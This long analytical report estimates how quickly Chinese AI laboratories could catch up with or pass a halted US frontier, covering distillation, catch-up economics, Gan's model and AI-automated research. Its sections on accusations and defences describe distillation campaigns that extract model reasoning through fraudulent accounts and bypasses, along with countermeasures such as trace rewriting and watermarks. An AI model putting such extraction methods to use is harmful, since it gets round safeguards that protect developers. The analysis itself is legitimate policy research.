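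DeepSeek's R1 paper also compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME when trained on R1's outputs, but 47% when trained by reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper way to make a small model good, but that going beyond the best existing models still takes stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

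Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On MATH, the student models matched models that had used at least hundreds of times more pretraining compute, but on GPQA they matched models that had used only several times more. There is less evidence across many benchmarks. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

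If the "several-fold" saving from distillation is threefold, it is worth a little over five months. That is how long a leader takes to triple its effective compute at twelvefold growth a year, the rate assumed earlier for OpenAI. Without distillation, a follower now five to eight months behind would therefore be 10 to 13 months behind. This rough estimate may be too high, because most of the evidence behind it comes from students much smaller than their teachers, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek build very large models.

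### The accusations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed counts, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", in some cases to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

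The numbers grew over the summer. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts, between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The token estimates below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange. Lambert made that assumption for the February campaigns, so the token estimate for Alibaba is especially uncertain.

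| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | 1.5–4 trillion |

For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning. MiniMax and Moonshot each collected several times that amount. DeepSeek collected less, and Lambert expected the effect on its next model to be negligible. He may have underestimated it, because a few billion well-chosen tokens were enough to produce the Qwen students in the table above.

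The US government has made the strongest claims. A White House memo in April accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of making distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

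Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after both. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but K3 came out just 37 days after Fable 5, so the data could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

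OpenAI's most recent accusation has the same problem. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The attempt began in the first week of July, about two weeks before K3's launch, so the data could have been more useful for K3.1 Pro, which followed in October. OpenAI connected part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

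CNAS reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread, and quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". There is little doubt that distillation happens, but as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out, the disclosures do not measure how much it contributes to Chinese AI.

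### Denials and evidence of independent work

DeepSeek's researchers denied the accusation about R1 in exchanges with referees for Nature, which published the R1 paper in September 2025. They said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. R1-Zero supports the denial, since it learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples.

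After US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for K3, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. A commentary from Fudan University questioned US motives, arguing that the White House memo aims to keep access to frontier AI, and competition in it, aligned with American interests. China responded to the September accusations by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

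The best reason to doubt that copying is central to followers' work is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers requires a model to learn from its own attempts. The aim is to find out which of its own habits work. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and no rival's outputs can replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, makes the same point. Copied data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and the big gains in ability come afterwards.

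Chinese laboratories have also invented methods that they could not have learned by querying Claude. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and that other laboratories have adopted. Copying also happens in the other direction. The US company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

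Distillation still matters. A model learns from reinforcement only if it sometimes succeeds, and CNAS argues that training first on a stronger model's solutions helps a student model solve more problems and so learn more from them. A small amount of copied data could therefore save a large amount of compute. CNAS also suggests that Chinese laboratories depend on US models because China has few companies that sell expert-written data and training tasks. The Zyphra developer disagrees that this is a lasting constraint, arguing that China has plenty of experts who could write such data and that laboratories distil because it is much cheaper than hiring them.

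Measuring directly how much copying helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Benchmark comparisons are also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles, which could mean that programming is easier to copy or that their developers care more about it.

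Watermarks might show whether one model was trained on another's outputs. A company can hide a statistical pattern in its model's text and later look for traces of it in a model suspected of copying. In *Watermark Basins*, models trained on watermarked text performed about as well as one trained on clean text, so watermarking need not make text less useful for training. A positive result for a Chinese model would be easier for outsiders to trust than account records that only the accuser can see.

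### Whether the crackdown has widened the lag

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so some of the fall could come from distillers hiding better. Even a real 90% cut to Alibaba's summer total would leave 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic found at all three laboratories in February.

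Losing access to frontier models' reasoning could hurt followers more than the volume of output they can still copy suggests. In the trace-rewriting experiments, Llama-3.2-3B scored 58% on GSM8K after training on full reasoning traces, but 5% after training on final answers alone. It scored 9% after training on traces that had been rewritten to make them less useful for training. The US agencies recommend a similar defence, in which companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers.

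Followers have substitutes for US frontier models' outputs. DeepSeek's R1 shows its full reasoning, and anyone can run it. *TraceForge* reports that its method worked essentially as well with answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as with answers from Claude or OpenAI models.

No good evidence yet shows that the crackdown has widened the lag. K3.1 Pro's wider gap on Artificial Analysis's index is consistent with a successful crackdown, but stronger US releases could also explain it. Moonshot also launched K3.1 Pro, which uses K3's base model, only 11 days after Anthropic announced its results. The late-November warning of a nine-month lag cited other causes besides the crackdown. Because developers need months to turn data into a finished model, a clear effect will probably first appear in models released in 2027.

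The earlier record is not much more informative. K3's lag of about five months at launch was shorter than the seven-month average Epoch AI has measured since 2023, and it came during the heaviest extraction Anthropic has reported. This is consistent with distillation playing a large role, but Moonshot built K3, and Alibaba did most of the known extraction that summer.

### If the stopped models stay on sale

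US companies could keep selling access to their models during a halt to training, and they would have strong financial reasons to do so. Followers could then keep querying the best public US models, which would no longer improve.

A frontier model might even be easier to distill for a while after a pause. MiniMax had to redirect its distillation campaign when Anthropic released a new model. During a pause, a laboratory could collect data from the same model for months, test what worked, and fill in the gaps. Distillation would keep helping until the follower came close to the frontier model's level. Under the earlier assumptions about compute and efficiency, a follower five to eight months behind would catch up in six to ten months, and continued sales of model access would be no reason to lengthen that forecast.

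This applies only to the public frontier. Followers would need their own research or other forms of diffusion to match any stronger models that US laboratories had kept private.

### If US laboratories withdraw them

If US companies instead closed access to their best models on the day of the halt, a follower would keep its saved outputs and its own models, including whatever those models had already learned from US ones. MiniMax and Moonshot may have 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from Claude between them. They could filter this data again and use it to train larger models, but they could not ask Claude new questions or have it grade new work. The saved outputs would therefore become less useful as the follower moved on to tasks they didn't cover.

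In the worst case for the follower, where distillation had tripled its effective compute and the whole benefit vanished, the catch-up time would rise from 6–10 months to 13–16. This overstates the effect, because a follower with saved data would lose only part of the benefit. Gan's formula gives a smaller delay. Assuming a six-month lag and no other form of diffusion, ending distillation at once would lengthen the catch-up time from 7 months to 8 if distillation supplied a quarter of the follower's progress, and from a little over 8 months to 12 if it supplied half. Saved outputs would shorten these delays too, so one to four months is a reasonable range for the increase.

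Open-weight models would also remain, but they would help some followers more than others. The best of them, nearly all Chinese, were about four months behind the closed frontier in early 2026 by Epoch AI's more generous measure. For a leading developer such as Moonshot, the strongest open-weight model available may be its own latest one, which can supply training data but no new skills. A weaker laboratory could still train on the outputs of Moonshot's models as it once did on Claude's. Withdrawal would therefore slow the leading follower most, and its Chinese rivals might catch up with it before any of them reached the stopped frontier.

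## Matching a stopped frontier and moving past it

A follower trying to match a stopped frontier knows that someone has already reached the target, roughly how large a model it took, and which approaches worked. To pass the frontier, it has to choose among untested research directions and pay for the experiments that fail.

That search can take a lot of compute. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works, and testing each takes a month of its experimental compute. The laboratory would need one month if it knew which idea works, and five and a half on average if it didn't.

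Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, described the difference between matching a frontier and moving past it at a Beijing conference on January 10, 2026. He said pretraining is very hard, but Chinese teams are confident of solving its problems within months because others have shown that it works. Nobody yet knows how to give models long-term memory or let them keep learning, and he thought people in China still preferred safer problems (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

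### The economics of catching up

Economists have studied the same problem in whole countries. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) judged Marx's claim that less developed countries follow the path of advanced ones to be half true. Germany did follow England's path in the nineteenth century, but countries that industrialise late do so differently, including in how fast they grow. They can adopt techniques that others spent decades working out. He also argued that the further behind a country was, the more it relied on special institutions to raise capital and direct its use.

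Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, build a model on this advantage. In the long run, every country in it grows as fast as the frontier. A country that grew more slowly would fall back until it had so much to adopt that its growth picked up, and one that grew faster would run out of things to adopt. How far behind a country settles depends on its education, management, credit and institutions. The roughly constant lag of Chinese AI models looks similar. But the advantage applies to adopting technology, and the three economists presume that it doesn't help with invention at the frontier.

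Some followers may have little reason to prepare to invent. *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2012) models economies for which imitation is more productive the further behind they are. As a result, some innovate while others choose to imitate and settle below the frontier. If the innovators stopped, the imitators would have to change strategy to pass them.

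*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) explains why that switch is hard. Firms in the paper's model both innovate and adopt existing technology, and picking skilled managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption. An economy far from the frontier can do well with heavy investment, established firms and long-term relationships, but one close to it does better with younger firms, less investment and stricter selection.

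Governments can help a country that is far behind by subsidising investment or limiting competition, because it might otherwise switch strategies too soon. But those policies can also trap it in the old strategy and stop it from ever reaching the frontier. In the 2002 version of the paper, the trap is more likely when firms that profit from the policies can bribe politicians to keep them.

This suggests that the best way for AI laboratories to match a frontier may be a poor way to pass it. A Chinese national project with pooled chips would suit the pursuit of a known target, since it could put most of its compute into one large model. It might be worse at choosing among untested ideas, especially if it replaced several competing laboratories with one. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the Beijing conference that the Chinese laboratories keep overtaking each other.

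The comparison is also limited because a country may need decades to change its banks, firms and laws, while a laboratory can reassign its researchers in a week. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, are already the kind of young firm that the 2006 paper associates with innovation.

### Chinese models have not led overall

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and this remained true in its later data. In mid-June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2. Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July, still well short of the record.

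Chinese developers have had plenty of opportunities to take the lead on the index. GPT-4 led for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Each time the lead changed, it went to another American model.

Still, setting the record means passing a moving frontier, which is harder than passing a stopped one. A follower that is always six months behind never sets a record, even though it keeps passing earlier frontiers. For example, K3 beat GPT-5 by 7 points a little over three months after Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had matched it. But Chinese developers could learn from the much stronger models that US laboratories had released in the meantime, so going that far past the frontier after a real halt would probably take more than three months.

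### Lin Junyang's 20%

At the Beijing conference, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said 20% and called that very optimistic.

Press reports changed both Lin's figure and the question it answered. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the estimate to researchers from several companies, although only Lin gives a figure in ChinaTalk's abridged transcript. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) applies it to leapfrogging the US leaders through fundamental breakthroughs, a condition absent from the moderator's question.

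Lin gave two main reasons. US laboratories had far more compute and put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to meet existing commitments. He also thought wealthy Americans were more willing to fund risky ventures, though he saw attitudes changing among younger Chinese researchers. Scarce compute might help Chinese companies by forcing them to design models and chips together. Alibaba's chip team had approached him about this in 2021, but neither side understood the other and they missed the chance.

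Yao disagreed and called the probability quite high because China had already gone from copying to leading in electric vehicles and other manufacturing. But he set conditions, including better chipmaking machines and more people willing to take risks on new ideas. Tang warned that the gap might be widening, since US companies kept most of their models closed.

The moderator asked about a race in which US laboratories keep going. A halt would remove their advantage in next-generation research, so Lin's 20% is too low for the chance that a Chinese company could pass a stopped frontier. The obstacles he described would still slow the company down, because it would need spare compute for experiments and a willingness to lose some of it on failures. It would also need to keep its best researchers. Alibaba lost Lin himself in March, and Caixin Global's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked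 Away* (2026) links his departure to the company's wider difficulty in retaining AI talent.

### Methods and tasks on which China led

The best-known Chinese methods that others now use are DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and GRPO.

A language model normally stores two long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier piece of the text it is processing. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing one much shorter list for each piece and reconstructing the keys and values from it.

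The usual approach to reinforcement learning trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will turn out, then compares the result with the prediction. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones and doesn't require a second model. Mistral in France and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle have both trained reasoning models with versions of GRPO.

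Moonshot has added methods of its own. Its head, Yang Zhilin, told the Beijing conference that Muon, an optimiser from outside the company, had doubled what Moonshot's models learned from each token. Moonshot developed a technique called QK-Clip to keep training stable at a trillion parameters. Yang also reported that a new design, Kimi Linear, ran six to ten times faster than standard attention and outperformed it on long tasks.

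These methods mostly let developers use known approaches with less compute. Yao drew the same distinction, saying that Chinese teams could do very well with few chips once an approach existed, but had yet to show that they could lead a new one. Passing a stopped frontier is a narrower task, and more efficient methods may be enough for it. A follower that doubles what a model learns from its data can train a stronger model with the same stock of chips.

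K3 also led every public US model at building web pages, the first time a Chinese model had topped that ranking. It scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. With that lead, K3 should win about 57% of votes between the two. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. A follower could therefore pass a stopped frontier in web design long before matching it in mathematics.

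### After parity in Gan's model

In Gan's model, the leader stops at 0 on a capability index whose maximum, 1, represents AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The baseline follower catches up after 12 months. It then gains nothing more from diffusion and advances at 0.131 times the leader's speed.

If the leader restarts at month 36, it still reaches the top first, at month 39.6. Its compute kept doubling every six months during the pause, so it restarts with 64 times as much. By the square-root rule, it works eight times as fast and finishes in 3.6 months instead of 18.

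The same assumptions show when the follower would finish. Let $p$ be the month in which it draws level and $\kappa$ its research speed relative to the leader's. Solving Gan's equations without further diffusion gives the month $t$ in which it reaches the top:

$$2^{t/12}=2^{p/12}+\frac{2^{18/12}-1}{\kappa}$$

With $p=12$ and $\kappa=0.131$, the answer is month 48. For the leader, $\kappa=1$ and the restart month, 36, replaces $p$, which gives Gan's figure of 39.6.

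The follower would still be ahead for about 26 months. When the leader restarts, the follower would have covered about a fifth of the index, and the leader would pass it within two months. Gan notes that even a temporary lead could matter, because a country might use it before either side reaches the top.

The leader finishes first mainly because the follower's own research is slow. The table applies the formula to Gan's other followers, all of which start six months behind. The last three columns count months from the start of the halt.

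| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Draws level | Leads by as much as it once trailed | Reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (baseline) | 1.7% | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.27 | about 7% | 9 | 17 | 37 |
| 0.42 | about 18% | 8 | 13 | 31 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Only the baseline follower finishes after the leader. A follower with about 5% or more of the leader's compute would finish first. Zhipu's research spending, at roughly 4% of OpenAI's, was just below that level, but a national project with pooled chips would be far above it. To finish before a follower with 18% of its compute, the leader would have to restart by about month 24.

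Gan also assumes that the leader keeps buying chips throughout a three-year pause, although its investors might not pay for them. If the leader's compute didn't grow until the restart, the leader would need the full 18 months and finish at month 54, six months after the baseline follower.

Another assumption in the model is that the leader learns nothing from a follower that has passed it, which puts the leader at a disadvantage. If the follower published its weights, the leader could restart from that level and finish in about two months instead of 3.6.

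### Passing by scale alone

A follower might not need new ideas, because it could keep making models larger and training them for longer with methods that already work. Tang called this "scaling the known" and the search for new paradigms "scaling the unknown". He described scaling as the dumbest way forward but said it still brings gains. Yao said larger pretraining runs and careful training on real tasks were steadily improving models for business customers without much radical innovation.

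K3 supports this view. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* argues that the model's practical performance may be about what you would expect from its size. Its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, though the later score of 157.3 is nearly two points higher.

The earlier assumptions about compute give a rough idea of how long a follower would take to pass the frontier by scaling up. If the leader's effective compute grew twelvefold a year while the frontier rose 14 points a year, a gain of 4 points required about twice the effective compute. But some of that rise came from new methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Models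 without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 4 points would require about five times the effective compute.

| Yearly growth of the follower's effective compute | Months from matching to 4 points ahead, at 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold (more chips, fast efficiency gains) | 4 | 10 |
| 3.75-fold (more chips, slow efficiency gains) | 6 | 15 |
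| 2.5-fold (more chips only) | 9 | 22 |

The 6-point column is probably too pessimistic, because reinforcement learning is now a known method that a follower can scale up too. The 14-point column assumes that reinforcement learning keeps improving models as much as it has so far, and that the follower has enough good practice tasks. So even without better methods, a follower could plausibly build a clearly stronger model within one or two years of catching up.

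Unreleased US models would delay that. scaling01 reports a rumour that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, and several US companies are working on models of that size. A Chinese developer that built one would still be repeating what others had done. To go further, it would have to pay for a training run larger than any whose results it knew, with fewer chips than the US laboratories had when they stopped.

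## How AI that does AI research changes the estimate

AI laboratories use their own models to write code, run experiments and choose among ideas. Better models speed up this research, which produces better models sooner. If the leader's progress accelerates this way, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability.

Suppose that the leader's speed has been doubling every six months, and that the follower repeats each of the leader's steps six months later.

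| Months from now | Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap at a six-month lag (points) | Catch-up time if the follower speeds up as the leader did | Catch-up time at 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.7 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 4 | 17 | 6 months | 17 months |
| 12 | 8 | 35 | 6 months | 35 months |
| 18 | 16 | 69 | 6 months | 69 months |

The last two columns describe followers with the same measured lag. One has automated its own research and can retrace the leader's path in six months, whenever the halt comes. The other kept up by copying, which ends with the halt under the table's assumptions, and its own research still adds only 1 point a month. Acceleration therefore makes it more important to know whether a follower has been keeping up through its own research or by copying.

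In Gan's scenario, the capability gap created by a six-month lag also grows, from 6% of the capability index when AI first automates machine-learning engineering to 71% when the leader's AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

### What a halt does to the feedback

A leader that stops capability research but keeps its models can leave its automated researchers idle or give them other work, most obviously safety research. Some evidence suggests they could do it. The think tank IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time of five to seven days.

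In Gan's model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. Moving the whole capability share to safety would make safety knowledge grow about 2.2 times as fast. A year at that rate would cut the risk from any later model by 89%, compared with 64% if safety research continued at its usual pace. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the use of the idle compute matters as well as the length of the halt.

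As the follower approaches the paused frontier, its research tools improve, but it has less left to copy. Its progress speeds up only if the better tools add more to its own research than it loses from diffusion. If half its progress initially came from diffusion, its own research would have to be twice as fast by the time it caught up just to maintain its initial overall pace. If 80% came from diffusion, its own research would have to be five times as fast.

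After an early halt, Gan's baseline follower, with a fixed stock of chips, would speed up only if its own research covered more than 4.6% of the index a month, nearly four times the leader's speed on the day of the halt. It covers only about 0.3% a month when it reaches the leader's level. Better tools shorten the last part of the catch-up, but the follower still slows down.

### How much AI speeds up research now

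The best measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range for the speedup was roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

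*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Researchers must become much more than 1.7 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast, because they also need compute. If the project's estimate for 1,000 times as many researchers scales down smoothly, research that is 1.7 times as fast would take about three times the labour. That is compatible with Thomas Kwa's estimate, summarised in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI.

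Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The estimate also falls from twofold to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

That drop fits an objection from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The near-doubling of the ECI's pace in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company has sped up this way once, so Anthropic's speedup may just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's. If so, AI-driven research accounts for much less of the acceleration than METR thinks,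 and a follower could get the same boost by copying a training method.

METR's other evidence concerns pretraining. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

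The ratio is so large partly because the earlier trend was nearly flat, so it does not mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The progress in between came mainly from reasoning and other training done after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

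Another possible explanation for the break does not involve automated research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research all at once, with a large stock of unused compute. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms. Because the break coincided with a known backlog, it is weak evidence about AI's contribution.

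The ECI shows no matching break either. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a Chinese laboratory. For a rough guess, we can assume that a follower's tools are as good as the leader's were at the same level of capability. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model with AI speeding up research 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. A follower six months behind in November would then have the 1.2-fold tools, and its research would speed up by another 42% by the time it reached the November frontier.

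AI that does AI research shortens the forecast modestly. Suppose a follower is 12 points behind and initially gains 2 points a month, half from its own research and half from sources that shrink in proportion to the gap. If its tools didn't improve, it would catch up in 8.3 months. If its own research sped up steadily and was 42% faster by the time it caught up, it would need 7.1 months.

### Labour or experiments

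How much AI can speed up AI research depends on what limits that research. AI can make up for a shortage of people to write code and think of ideas, but if compute is scarce, additional researchers will mostly be waiting to run experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the second view. Its model assumes that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out a takeoff in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. The paper describes this assumption as plausible and convenient, but notes that the model would stop working if such a takeoff began.

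METR's findings at Anthropic count against the strict version of this view. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic has far more chips than any Chinese start-up, so its research may be limited by labour, while a follower's would be limited by how many experiments it could run. IFP adds that a lack of data could limit progress, and that gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. It thinks full automation might only sustain the current trend.

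Which of the earlier forecasts applies to a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute depends on whether experiments or labour limit its research. If experiments are the limit, better tools don't help, and the follower needs 19 months, as in the forecast with slow efficiency gains. If labour is the limit and the follower has as many good researchers as the leader, it needs only 12 months, and tools that doubled the speed of its research would cut that to eight.

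The eight-month figure is too optimistic, because a company with less compute than its rival cannot run as many copies of a model to do research, even if it can hire as many people. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading US laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is almost exactly what Gan's square-root rule predicts. Under that rule, the follower in our example would work at about 35% of the leader's speed. If AI then doubled the follower's speed, the follower would catch up in about 15 months, which seems a better guess than either extreme.

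Parrack uses the estimate to argue for a slowdown, in which a US laboratory could match a Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. Under a complete halt, the leader's advantage in chips has no effect until it restarts.

### Halting before or after automation

A later halt leaves the follower with a wider gap to close, but also with better tools and more chips. Solving Gan's equations for later halt dates shows the net effect. The fourth column assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing but its AI tools stop improving on the day of the halt. The last column gives the time between the follower catching up and AI surpassing human scientists in every field.

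| Halt (months after AI automates machine-learning engineering) | Gap (share of the index) | Catch-up time (months) | Catch-up time with unchanging tools | Months from drawing level to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 12.0 | 12.5 | 36 |
| 12 | 19% | 11.4 | 13.0 | 17 |
| 15 | 30% | 10.9 | 13.4 | 10 |
| 18 | 64% | 9.5 | 14.7 | 0 |

The gap grows elevenfold, yet the catch-up time falls by two and a half months. If the halt comes at the earliest date, better tools save the follower only two weeks, compared with about five months at the latest date. The tools eventually outweigh the fading of diffusion only in the last row, where the follower slows down for about five months and then speeds up until it draws level.

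These results depend on the assumption that diffusion closes the same share of the gap each month, however wide the gap is. That may overstate how quickly a follower could absorb a year of automated research. If diffusion ended on the day of the halt, the catch-up time would be about 20 months for the earliest halt and 18 for the latest, so the date of the halt would still matter little. The date would matter much more for a follower that could not automate its own research, like the one in the first table that stays at 1 point a month.

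The date of the halt has a larger effect on how quickly the follower advances after it draws level. The follower needs another three years to reach the top of the index after the earliest halt, but only ten months after a halt at month 15. The later halt would therefore give the leader much less time to notice that it had lost its lead and restart.

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI that does AI research changes the estimate little. The leader would not have accelerated much before the halt, so the gap would not have widened, and the follower's chips would still determine how fast it progressed.

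A halt at the end of 2026 would probably fall before the first row of the table, but a slightly later halt might not. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed. By November, they and their colleagues expected that in 2027 there would be AI that a company would choose on its own over the best human researchers working without AI. They also warned that if US companies trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. A follower with the stolen recipe would still need the chips to train the system, but it would have skipped most of the research that the table measures in months.

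## Whether a follower would want to go on

Every forecast of catch-up time assumes that the follower keeps trying. Whether China would keep trying depends on its government, its laboratories and their investors, each of which has different reasons to continue.

### What the Chinese government wants

The Chinese government may not be aiming for the most capable AI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI that makes many industries more productive and are not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most intellectual work. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services, and the latest five-year plan gives priority to robotics.

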